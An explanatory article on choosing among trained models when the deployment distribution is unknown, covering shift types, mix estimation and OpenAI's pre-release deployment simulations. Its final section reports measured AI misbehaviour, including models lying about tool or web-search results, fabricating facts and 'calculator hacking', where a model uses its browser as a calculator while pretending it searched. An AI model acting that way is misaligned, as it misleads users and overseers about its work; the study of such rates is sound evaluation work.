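# Choosing which model to deploy when the deployment distribution is unknown

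## Why the best model in testing may not be the best in use

Model selection is the choice of one trained model from several that could do the same job. Usually, a developer sets aside some labelled examples, runs every model on them and keeps the one with the fewest errors. This works well if the examples resemble the inputs the model will receive after release, but often they don't. A hospital may buy a new scanner, or people may use a product outside the country it was meant for, and the developer may have only a rough idea beforehand of what will change. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. It tends to make models perform worse, but it can also change which model is best.

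### Risk and the three kinds of shift

A candidate model is one of the finite set of trained models from which the developer picks. Its risk is its expected loss, or for a classifier its error rate, under a stated distribution. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, write this as

R(h; p) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from p

where h is the model, x an input, y the correct answer and p a distribution over such pairs. The loss ℓ might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A model therefore has no single risk. It has one under the source distribution, from which the labelled validation data came, and another under the deployment distribution, which covers the inputs and correct answers that the model will meet in use. Many papers call the deployment distribution the target distribution.

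The average loss on the validation data estimates the source risk. The correct answers are typically missing when a deployed model makes its prediction, as Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, so a developer can rarely estimate the deployment risk this way.

The source and deployment distributions can differ in three basic ways:

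- Covariate shift: the inputs change in frequency, while the correct answer for a given input stays the same. More long contracts arrive, but each contract still belongs in the category it belonged in before.
- Label shift: the classes change in frequency, while the inputs within each class stay the same. Spam rises from 5% of messages to 20% and reads just as it always did.
- Conditional shift: the relation between inputs and correct answers itself changes. A company rewrites its filing rules, and an invoice that used to count as travel now counts as events.

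Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y|x), label shift changes p(y) but not p(x|y), and conditional shift changes p(y|x). These categories overlap somewhat, because label shift can change p(y|x) too. When spam becomes more common, for example, an ambiguous message is more likely to be spam than it was before. But under label shift, this change comes entirely from the new class proportions, so a developer who knows them can correct for it.

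Conditional shift is harder to handle because the validation labels are out of date or come from people who label differently. Gruber and colleagues give the example of occupation coding, in which experts assign codes to short survey answers about people's jobs. Two experts from the same institute agreed on about 71% or 84% of cases, depending on the institute, while experts from different institutes agreed on 57%. A model that looks excellent against one institute's labels may look mediocre against another's, even if the survey answers are identical. Real shifts also combine several types. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) describes medical scans in which patient demographics, disease frequency and the patient attributes that occur together all change at once.

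### A small example

Suppose a developer validates three document classifiers, A, B and C, on 1,000 cases from three domains. A domain is a recognisable source or kind of data, and the three here are short English texts, long documents and non-English texts.

| Domain | Validation cases | Errors, model A | Errors, model B | Errors, model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short English texts | 800 | 4% | 6% | 12% |
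| Long documents | 100 | 20% | 13% | 12% |
| Non-English texts | 100 | 10% | 8% | 11% |
| All validation cases | 1,000 | 6.2% | 6.9% | 11.9% |

Going by the averages, the developer picks A. But A leads only on short English texts, which make up four fifths of the validation set. The deployment mix, meaning the share of deployment inputs that comes from each domain, may be quite different. If the error rates within each domain stay as they are, a model's deployment risk is just the average of its three rates weighted by the deployment mix:

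| Deployment mix (short / long / non-English) | A | B | C | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 6.2% | 6.9% | 11.9% | A |
| 65 / 10 / 25 | 7.1% | 7.2% | 11.8% | A |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 7.8% | 7.6% | 11.9% | B |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 11.6% | 9.2% | 11.8% | B |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 20.0% | 13.0% | 12.0% | C |

If l is the share of long documents and n is the share of non-English texts, A beats B only while 9l + 4n is less than 2. Non-English texts can rise from 10% to 25% and A is still better, while a smaller rise in long documents, from 10% to 20%, makes B better. The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to whether it changes which model is better. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with models already in use. Because labels are often late or absent, operators commonly watch for changes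 in the inputs instead, but they can detect a change without knowing how it affects the model.

Selection regret is the risk of the chosen model minus the risk of the best candidate, both under the deployment distribution. In the 40 / 40 / 20 mix, a developer who chose A has a regret of 11.6 − 9.2 = 2.4 percentage points. A's error rate is 5.4 points higher than in testing, but most of that increase was unavoidable with these three candidates.

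The same problem appears in real data on apartment prices in Dubai. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 192 months of sales to compare rules for how much past validation data to use when choosing one of ten price models each month. Using the whole history led to an average squared error of 0.095 (on the logarithm of the price). Using only the latest four months reduced it to 0.069. Both rules chose from the same ten models, so the entire difference came from selection.

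Rank reversals are also easy to find among language models. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to a prompt and vote for the better one. Their data held about 136,000 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025, and roughly 30% of the prompts were about programming. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing and analysis, so a firm that wanted a model to clean up tables would have chosen badly by following the overall ranking. That ranking would have worked well for some other uses, such as home-maintenance questions, where its rank correlation with the category ranking was above 0.93, compared with 0.60 for data processing.

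These figures need some caution because votes are only a rough stand-in for risk. Jung and colleagues found that on maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, voters preferred the right one 74% of the time. Slicing the data also leaves fewer votes per slice. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) puts confidence intervals on the ranks of ten models from the same source. On prompts whose only tag was "specificity", Grok-4 rose from third to first, and its interval contained only first place. Qwen-Max fell from fourth to tenth, but its interval ran from sixth to tenth. Most of the other models' intervals were so wide that their apparent rank changes could be noise. The small example has the same weakness. A and B differ by seven errors in 1,000 cases overall and by seven in 100 on long documents, which is not much evidence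 either way. It is simplest to treat the error rates as exact in the arguments that follow.

### Estimating a risk and ranking models are different tasks

A developer deciding whether to release a model at all needs to know the deployment risk itself. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) estimate a single model's risk in a new setting before deployment. They correct both for covariate shift and for the way past decisions determined which outcomes were recorded. On hospital records, their estimates were closer to the true risk than those from methods that correct for only one of these problems.

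A developer who has already decided to release one of three models only needs to know how their risks rank, and the ranking can be correct even when the risk estimates are very inaccurate. Suppose a tenth of the deployment inputs are unreadable scans, which every model gets wrong half the time, and the rest follow the validation mix. The risks are 10.6% for A, 11.2% for B and 15.7% for C. A is still the right choice, although its validation estimate was off by more than four percentage points.

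Han and colleagues prove a bound that makes this exact for two models. If the developer picks the model with the lower estimated risk, then

selection regret ≤ | (estimated risk of model 1 − estimated risk of model 2) − (true risk of model 1 − true risk of model 2) |

The regret from choosing between two models is at most the error in the estimated gap between their risks. If the choice is right, the regret is zero. If it is wrong, the estimated and true gaps have opposite signs, so they differ by at least the size of the true gap, which is the regret. An error common to both risk estimates cancels in the subtraction. Running both models on the same examples also helps, because the noise then comes from variation in the difference between their losses, which can be far smaller than the variation in either loss. For regression with unchanged input frequencies, Han and colleagues get a sharper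 guarantee this way, and they note that estimating the two risks separately would not give it.

A method that estimates risk more accurately can be worse at selecting a model. Cross-validation estimates risk by repeatedly splitting the data into a part for training and a part for validation. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) reports experiments in which leaving out one example at a time gave the best risk estimates, but splitting the data into ten parts led to better choices of model. The survey explains that selection depends on correctly identifying which of two models has the lower risk when both are close to the best one. This is easier than estimating risk accurately when the candidates' risks are far apart, but it can be hard when they are nearly tied.

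### Underspecification

If every shift hurt all candidates about equally, ordinary testing would still find the best one, and there is evidence that shifts often come close to this. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the accuracy of a wide range of image models on ordinary and shifted test data, using tasks that included satellite pictures and wildlife photographs. The two accuracies were closely correlated across architectures, training set sizes and training times. Where that pattern holds, picking the model that scores best on the ordinary test is a good policy. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for a set of tissue images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data together with irrelevant features can turn the correlation negative, so that models with higher test accuracy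 do worse after the shift.

A close correlation across many models also doesn't show how the top few, whose test scores are nearly equal, will compare in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Incidental choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights, then determine which of these models the developer gets.

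Their simplest illustration is a standard model of an epidemic, with transmission rate β and an infectious period of D days. Early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives the same growth rate, 0.2 per day, as a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. A forecaster therefore can't use accuracy on the early data to choose between the two pairs, even though the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak and the second predicts under 5%.

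Neural networks that score almost the same in testing can differ more when the images change. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. On the ordinary ImageNet test set, all of them scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The ordinary score did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the altered images, since the confidence intervals for the correlation all included zero. With brightness changes, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the effect depends a good deal on the type of shift.

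The same thing happened in medicine. The performance of ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. In genomics, 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, built from different but nearly interchangeable genetic markers, did about equally well on British participants in a large health database. Their ranking on those participants had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on non-British participants.

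D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which models learn a shortcut from the training data that will not work later. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Identically trained models would be expected to share that flaw, and a flaw shared equally by all candidates does not affect their ranking, though it may be a reason to release none of them. Underspecification matters directly for selection because it causes models that looked the same in testing to perform differently in use. One of the tied models may still be good, and the developer can identify it if they find a test that tells the models apart. In later work, Jiang and Teney also describe generalisation to new distributions as fundamentally underspecified, and say this is why different training methods perform best under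 different shifts.

### What a developer may have to work with

Any further test has to draw on some knowledge of deployment, or on a substitute for it. What a developer can do depends on which of these is to hand:

- Past traffic, which the developer can replay through every candidate.
- Unlabelled deployment inputs, which allow reweighting of the validation results by importance weights, the ratios of how frequent an input is in deployment to how frequent it is in validation. They also allow a check on how often the candidates agree with one another, which *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses to judge whether the ordinary test ranking will carry over.
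- A few deployment labels, which allow a direct comparison of the leading candidates.
- A list of plausible domains without their shares, which allows a choice for the worst plausible case.
- None of these, which leaves rehearsal: holding whole domains out of training and testing the candidates on them. Ordinary cross-validation on the source data is a weak substitute, since, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes, covariate shift biases it.

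## Estimating the mix of cases a model will meet

A developer who can estimate the deployment mix can weight each model's error rates by it, as in the small example. The estimate only needs to be accurate enough to show which model has the lowest risk, so a rough guess sometimes suffices.

### How exact the estimate must be

Fix non-English texts at 10% of deployment and let p be the share of long documents, so that short English texts make up 0.9 − p. In percentage points, the risks of models A and B are

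A: 4(0.9 − p) + 20p + 10(0.1) = 4.6 + 16p

B: 6(0.9 − p) + 13p + 8(0.1) = 6.2 + 7p

A has lower risk than B when 9p is less than 1.6, or when long documents make up less than 17.8% of deployment. Model C's risk is 11.9% whatever p is, so C is the best choice only above 81%. A developer who is confident that long documents will stay below 15% can pick A, and one who expects between 30% and 60% can pick B, even though that range is wide. A better estimate is useful only if the plausible range includes 17.8% or 81%, where the best choice changes.

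The difference between the two risks is 9p − 1.6 points, so choosing the wrong model near the switching point adds little risk. Choosing A adds 2 points of risk if long documents turn out to be 40% of deployment, but only about a tenth of a point if they turn out to be 19%.

### Correcting a classifier's counts

Suppose the developer obtains 1,000 unlabelled deployment inputs from logs. To protect privacy, the logs contain only the first page of each document, so the developer can't tell how long each document is. The developer trains a domain classifier to guess from the first page whether a document is long. On the validation cases, it flags 90 of the 100 long documents (90%) and 45 of the 900 others (5%). On the deployment inputs, it flags 190 of the 1,000 (19%).

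Taken at face value, 19% is above the switching point and favours B. But the classifier misses some long documents and wrongly flags some others. If the true share is p, it should flag 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) of the inputs, which is 0.05 + 0.85p. Setting this equal to 0.19 gives

p = (0.19 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 16.5%

and the corrected figure favours A. In general,

true share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

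Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and machine-learning researchers often call it the adjusted count. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses it to correct for an automated judge's mistakes.

With 1,000 inputs, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 13.6% to 19.3%. The classifier's error rates are also uncertain, because they were estimated from a limited number of validation cases. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a variance formula that includes both sources of error. With the counts here, that formula gives a wider interval of about 13.1% to 19.9%.

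Both intervals include 17.8%, so either model could be better, but the choice hardly matters. If the true share is 16.5%, choosing B raises the error rate by 0.12 percentage points, or about one extra error in 850 documents. Over the narrower interval, choosing the wrong model would raise the error rate by at most 0.14 points if that model is A and 0.38 points if it is B, so A is the sensible pick. Collecting more inputs would narrow the interval, but the switching point is also uncertain because it depends on error rates measured on only 100 long documents. If A's true disadvantage on long documents were 5 points instead of 7, the switching point would be 22.9%, and if it were 9 points, 14.5%.

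The developer could also read a random sample of full deployment documents and record which are long. This usually takes much less work than finding the correct answer for each one. Checking 200 would give the share of long documents to within about 5.1 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference improves on this by taking the share of unchecked inputs that the classifier labels as long and subtracting the classifier's average error on the checked ones. With 200 checked and 1,000 unchecked inputs, the margin falls to about 4.1 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that this method has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the checked inputs are a random sample of the same population. The margin is still wider than in the calculation from validation data, but the developer no longer has to assume that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate in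 deployment as in validation.

### Several classes or domains at once

The same correction works under label shift, with classes in place of domains. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) extend it to any number of classes and call the method black-box shift estimation because it needs only a classifier's outputs. Their motivating example is a pneumonia classifier that flags about 0.1% of patients in most months but 5% in January.

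If the inputs within each class stay the same, so do the classifier's habits of confusion. The share of deployment inputs that it assigns to class i is therefore

q(predicted i) = Σⱼ p(predicted i | true j) q(true j)

where p refers to the validation data and q to deployment. There is one such equation for each class. The developer measures the left-hand side on unlabelled deployment inputs and the conditional probabilities on validation data, then solves for the true shares. In matrix form,

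w = C⁻¹μ

where μ lists the shares of predictions in deployment, C is the confusion matrix (the share of validation cases with each combination of predicted and true class), and w lists each class's deployment share divided by its validation share.

The method rests on three assumptions: label shift holds, every class in deployment also appears in the validation data, and C is invertible. The last condition fails if the classifier's predictions for one class can be reproduced by mixing its predictions for others. The classifier can otherwise be biased or inaccurate. Lipton and colleagues also bound the squared error of w by a constant times

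(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

with n validation cases, m deployment inputs and k classes. The quantity σ, the smallest eigenvalue of C, measures how well the classifier separates the classes. Even for a perfect classifier it equals the validation share of the rarest class, so the guarantee is weak when a class hardly appears in the validation data.

A developer can estimate the deployment mix by treating each domain as a class. Zhou and Cheng (2025), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, do this for questions to a language model. They assign each question to the domain whose average embedding (a numerical representation of text) is most similar to the question's, and count the assignments. They then estimate the mix by applying to these counts the inverse of a matrix that records how often questions from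 each domain are assigned to each domain.

An older method uses the classifier's probabilities instead of only its top choices. Saerens and colleagues proposed it in 2002 as an application of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit models with unobserved variables. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) sets out the procedure. It starts with the validation shares p(i) as the estimates q(i) and repeats two steps:

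1. Adjust the classifier's probabilities p(i|x) for each input x to the current estimates: q(i|x) = [q(i)/p(i)] p(i|x) / Σⱼ [q(j)/p(j)] p(j|x).
2. Set each new q(i) to the average of q(i|x) over all the deployment inputs.

In the document example, the classifier flagged 135 validation cases, of which 90 were long, and did not flag 865, of which 10 were long. Suppose it therefore reports a 66.7% probability that the input is long for every flagged input and 1.2% for every other. Starting from the validation share of 10%, the estimate rises to 13.6% in the first round, 15.4% in the second and 16.1% in the third, and settles at 16.5%, the same as the corrected count.

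Suppose the classifier is so overconfident that it reports 100% for every flagged input and 0% for the rest. Step 1 then changes nothing, and the method returns the raw count of 19%, which favours the wrong model. The probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that among validation inputs given the same set of probabilities, the classes occur at those rates. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that calibration and an invertible confusion matrix are enough for the estimates to converge on the true shares. In the paper's experiments, expectation-maximisation with calibrated probabilities had a squared error 2 to 10 times lower than the confusion-matrix method, depending on the size of the shift. The paper attributes the gain to information that the confusion matrix discards, since it treats a barely flagged input the same as an obvious one.

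Averaging the calibrated probabilities once is not enough, because they still reflect the mix in the validation set. In the example, that set has few long documents, and the average is 13.6%, the result of the first round. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) estimate an unknown mix by averaging a domain classifier's probabilities. Their guarantee requires the average to be right in every deployment the developer considers possible, a condition called multiaccuracy. Calibration on the validation mix alone does not ensure multiaccuracy.

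In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) propose a method that needs a weaker form of calibration. It counts the classes of the most confident predictions first, then works through the remaining inputs in order of confidence, updating its estimate of the class shares after each one. The method beat expectation-maximisation on handwritten digits and small photographs. Garg and colleagues used the same two image collections. Experimenters can set the class shares in these collections to make label shift hold exactly, but a developer can't be sure that it holds in real traffic.

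### Where the corrections fail

These methods become less reliable as domains get harder to tell apart. If the document classifier flagged 55% of long documents and 45% of the others, the correction would divide by 0.10 instead of 0.85. With 1,000 inputs, the 95% margin of error would grow from about 3 percentage points to about 31, making the estimate useless for choosing between A and B. If the classifier flagged both groups at the same rate, the correction would divide by zero and give no estimate.

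Having many similar domains causes the same trouble. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses confusion-matrix inversion to estimate what kinds of text a language model was trained on from the text it generates. The overlap between the estimated and documented mixes, which would be 100% if they were identical, was 79–95% for four models with 6 broad domains and 62–66% for three models with 17 domains. It was only 30% for a code model with 87 programming languages. Some of that error may arise because a model's output doesn't follow its training mix exactly, a problem that a developer counting real inputs would not have. Even so, an overlap of 79% means that 21% of the mix is assigned to the wrong domains, and moving just 8% from short texts to long documents is enough to make B better than A. Merging domains on which the candidates perform similarly is therefore sensible, since errors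 in dividing inputs between them barely affect the choice.

Luo and colleagues also assume that they know every domain. When a new one appears, the correction assigns its inputs to the old ones, often without warning. Suppose long documents are still 10% of deployment, but another 10% are spreadsheets, a type absent from validation, and the classifier flags 60% of them as long documents. It then flags 19% of all inputs, as before (9% from long documents, 6% from spreadsheets and 4% from everything else), and the formula again returns 16.5% long documents. The candidates' error rates on spreadsheets are unknown, so even a perfect count would not be enough to choose a model. Reading a few dozen deployment inputs would probably reveal the spreadsheets.

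The classifier's error rates can also change within familiar domains. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to an automatic scorer of chatbot conversations, using an audit of 288 rows to correct scores on a separate target set. It notes that a larger audit would narrow the interval, but the correction would still assume that the error rates carry over to the target set.

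When a category is rare, even a small error rate can badly distort the estimate of how common it is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a category that makes up 0.1% of content. If a labeller finds 90% of it and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of the flags are false and the raw count is nearly double the true one. Correcting the count for these two rates works perfectly if the developer knows both exactly, but measuring such a small false-flag rate takes thousands of examples. A labeller may also flag nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for customer-transaction agents, describes a batch in which the judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. With zero flags, the corrected estimate is zero or negative regardless of how many defects there are.

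### When classes and inputs change together

Weighting a model's error rate in each domain by that domain's share of cases assumes that the error rates stay the same in deployment. Suppose contracts become more common among long documents but not among short ones. If A is especially bad at contracts, its error rate on long documents will rise above 20%, and even a perfect estimate of the domain shares won't correct for it. Label shift does not describe this change either, because the contracts in deployment are longer on average than those in validation.

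*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) defines sparse joint shift, in which the joint distribution of the class and a few input features may change, while the distribution of the remaining features, given those features and the class, stays the same. Label shift is the special case with no shifted features. In the example, the domain could be the one shifted feature, so the share of contracts could change separately in each domain.

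The SEES method searches for weights that make the labelled validation data resemble the unlabelled deployment inputs. Each weight may depend only on the class and a few features, which are treated as the shifted ones. SEES then uses the weighted data to estimate how much a model's accuracy will change. The true answer can be recovered only if the unshifted features differ enough between the possible combinations of class and shifted features, much as confusion-matrix inversion needs distinguishable classes.

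One test used a model that predicts positive COVID-19 results. The researchers raised the positive rate from 40% to 80% among older people and from 40% to 50% among younger people, which changed the model's accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated a change of 16.7 points, black-box shift estimation estimated 26.3, and a density-ratio method that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6. On real differences between US states and between years, two versions of SEES had typical errors of 1.7 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the other two methods.

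The extra flexibility of SEES has drawbacks. Its errors often grew as more features shifted, and it did slightly worse than black-box shift estimation when only the class shares had changed. On the insurance data, the version of SEES for discrete features was also slightly worse, with an error of 2.2 points against 2.1. Black-box shift estimation is simpler and is the better choice for a developer with good reason to believe in label shift.

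### Estimates made before any inputs arrive

Before launch, a developer may have no deployment inputs to count and must then rely on judgement. Because risk is a weighted average, the developer needs only the expected share of each domain to minimise expected risk, provided the error rates within domains stay fixed. Someone who thinks long documents are equally likely to be 5% or 25% of deployment should choose as if the share were 15%, which means choosing A.

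The developer can therefore ask sales staff or prospective customers a fairly narrow question, such as whether long documents will make up more or less than 18% of cases. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* that getting a full probability distribution from experts takes structured interviews, which are slow and expensive. This has led researchers to ask language models instead.

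Hobor and colleagues asked eleven models for 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, with 95% intervals. The larger models were more accurate, and the best had median errors of roughly 16–24% of the true value. But the intervals contained the true value only 9–44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. On US health questions about proportions, the median guess was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. A similar underestimate of the share of long documents would push a developer towards A. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found the same overconfidence on rough-estimation questions, where 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

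*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested such guesses across six models and found them about as accurate as estimates from five real samples. An estimate of the share of long documents from five hand-checked inputs would have a standard error of about 17 percentage points. A guess this rough is better than nothing before launch, but a day's traffic would give a better estimate.

Overconfidence does the most harm when the developer combines a guess with data. Suppose a language model guesses that 25% of documents will be long, with a 95% interval of 22% to 28%. Getting an interval that narrow from data would take about 800 hand-checked inputs. The developer's 1,000 classified inputs are only as informative as about 460 hand-checked ones, because the classifier makes errors. If the developer gives the guess the weight of 800 inputs, the combined estimate is 21.9% and the developer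 chooses B, but if the guess counts as only five inputs, the estimate is 16.6% and the developer chooses A.

One remedy is to widen the intervals using questions with known answers. Hobor and colleagues did this with conformal prediction, which measures how far past guesses missed, relative to the width of their intervals, and widens new intervals to match. Coverage then came close to 95% in most cases. A company with records of earlier launches could ask for forecasts of those deployment mixes and check them in the same way, although a few launches would give only a rough correction. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) uses a different safeguard for regression models. It takes the pattern of a prior (a distribution chosen before seeing the data) from a language model and uses cross-validation to decide how much weight to give it, so a misleading prior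 can receive no weight.

It may also be easier for a language model to identify which known domains resemble the deployment than to supply percentages. In *Language-Induced Priors for Domain Adaptation*, Chen, Zhou and Al Kontar (2026) describe the new setting to a language model and repeatedly ask which of a few domains, if any, matches it best. They turn the answers into a probability that each domain is relevant, then update it as data arrive. In one experiment, they trained a simulated hopping robot for the gravity of Venus, 8.87 m/s², using data from ten other gravities. With only 64 recorded steps from the target setting, the method scored 2,686 with advice from Claude Opus 4.7 and 1,190 with no advice. Advice from Gemini 3 Flash wrongly favoured a gravity of 7 but still raised the score to 1,702. At 512 steps, however, the method scored 1,767 with the mistaken advice and 2,646 with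 none. By 1,024 steps, the data had overridden the mistake.

Results in ordinary regression are less encouraging. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) tests priors from language models on six problems with 20 training examples each. The priors beat the best conventional alternative on four of the six, which could easily happen by chance.

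## Replaying past traffic through candidate models

A developer who has run a similar product before can use its logs, rather than a guess, to forecast what people will send the new one. The simplest forecast is that they will send much the same things. The developer can then run the logged inputs through every candidate model and compare the results.

In the document example, suppose an older classifier handled 5,000 documents last month. If the developer runs A, B and C on those documents, they don't need to estimate the deployment mix, because each kind of document appears as often as customers sent it. The logs also contain combinations that the validation set may lack, such as long contracts in Spanish. The logs don't contain the correct answers, so someone still has to grade a sample of the outputs.

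Customers would have sent the same documents whichever classifier was running. Conversations are harder to replay, because each chatbot reply influences what the user types next.

### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI handles this for ChatGPT. Their method has five steps:

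1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each listed kind, have a language model with a fixed prompt grade every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
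5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was the share of its replies that graders flagged when it answered conversation prefixes from the deployment of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The real rate is the share flagged when GPT-5.4 is in actual use. The same graders produce both rates, so their consistent mistakes don't show up as forecast errors, but those mistakes could still mislead the developer about how much harm a model does.

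Regenerating a single reply doesn't show how the user would have responded to it. But in early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four releases of GPT-5 models that reason before answering, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts describe only the remaining traffic. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate speech, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about the results of a web search. The researchers fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the real rates, and made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

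### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other assumes that each misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model.

The challenging prompts covered nine categories of disallowed content. Across three changes of model, the real rate in a category rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they had produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7, a much smaller lead. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the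 prompts in 16.

Predicting the direction of a change amounts to ranking two models, so these results are the most useful for model selection. However, they concern successive releases rather than candidates for the same release. A developer who releases one of several candidates normally never learns how the others would have performed, which makes selection regret hard to measure.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and release, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are far more common than others in every release. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and gave unsafe answers about self-harm in about 4. A forecaster who knew only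 that fabrication is common and unsafe self-harm advice is rare would also get a high correlation.

Assuming that rates will not change from the previous model is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat it overall (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The p-value was 0.20 before the researchers corrected a transcription error in one of GPT-5.2's rates.

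This is a serious weakness for predicting how much misbehaviour to expect, but it matters less for choosing a model. Last release's rates are the same whichever candidate the developer picks, so the developer can't use them to rank the candidates.

The individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied a lot in accuracy. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, close to the simulation's prediction of 198. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better guess.

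Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers know of in the ChatGPT traffic from these releases. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and they later found that the automated audit would have caught it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people start sending different messages or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by replaying its own traffic through it. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate splits into two factors:

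r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left-hand bracket measures the change in traffic, because only the prefixes differ between its two rates. The right-hand bracket measures the fidelity of the environment, because it compares a simulated rate with a real one for the same deployment. If one bracket equals 2 and the other equals 0.5, the errors cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

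The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed. For these releases, then, the previous model's traffic was a fairly good stand-in for the next one's.

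If an error in the simulated environment multiplies every candidate's rate by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this by comparing two simulations, which replayed the same kind of GPT-5.5 conversations through GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The other changes in disallowed content were not statistically significant. The significance threshold was lenient, since about one comparison in ten would pass it by chance.

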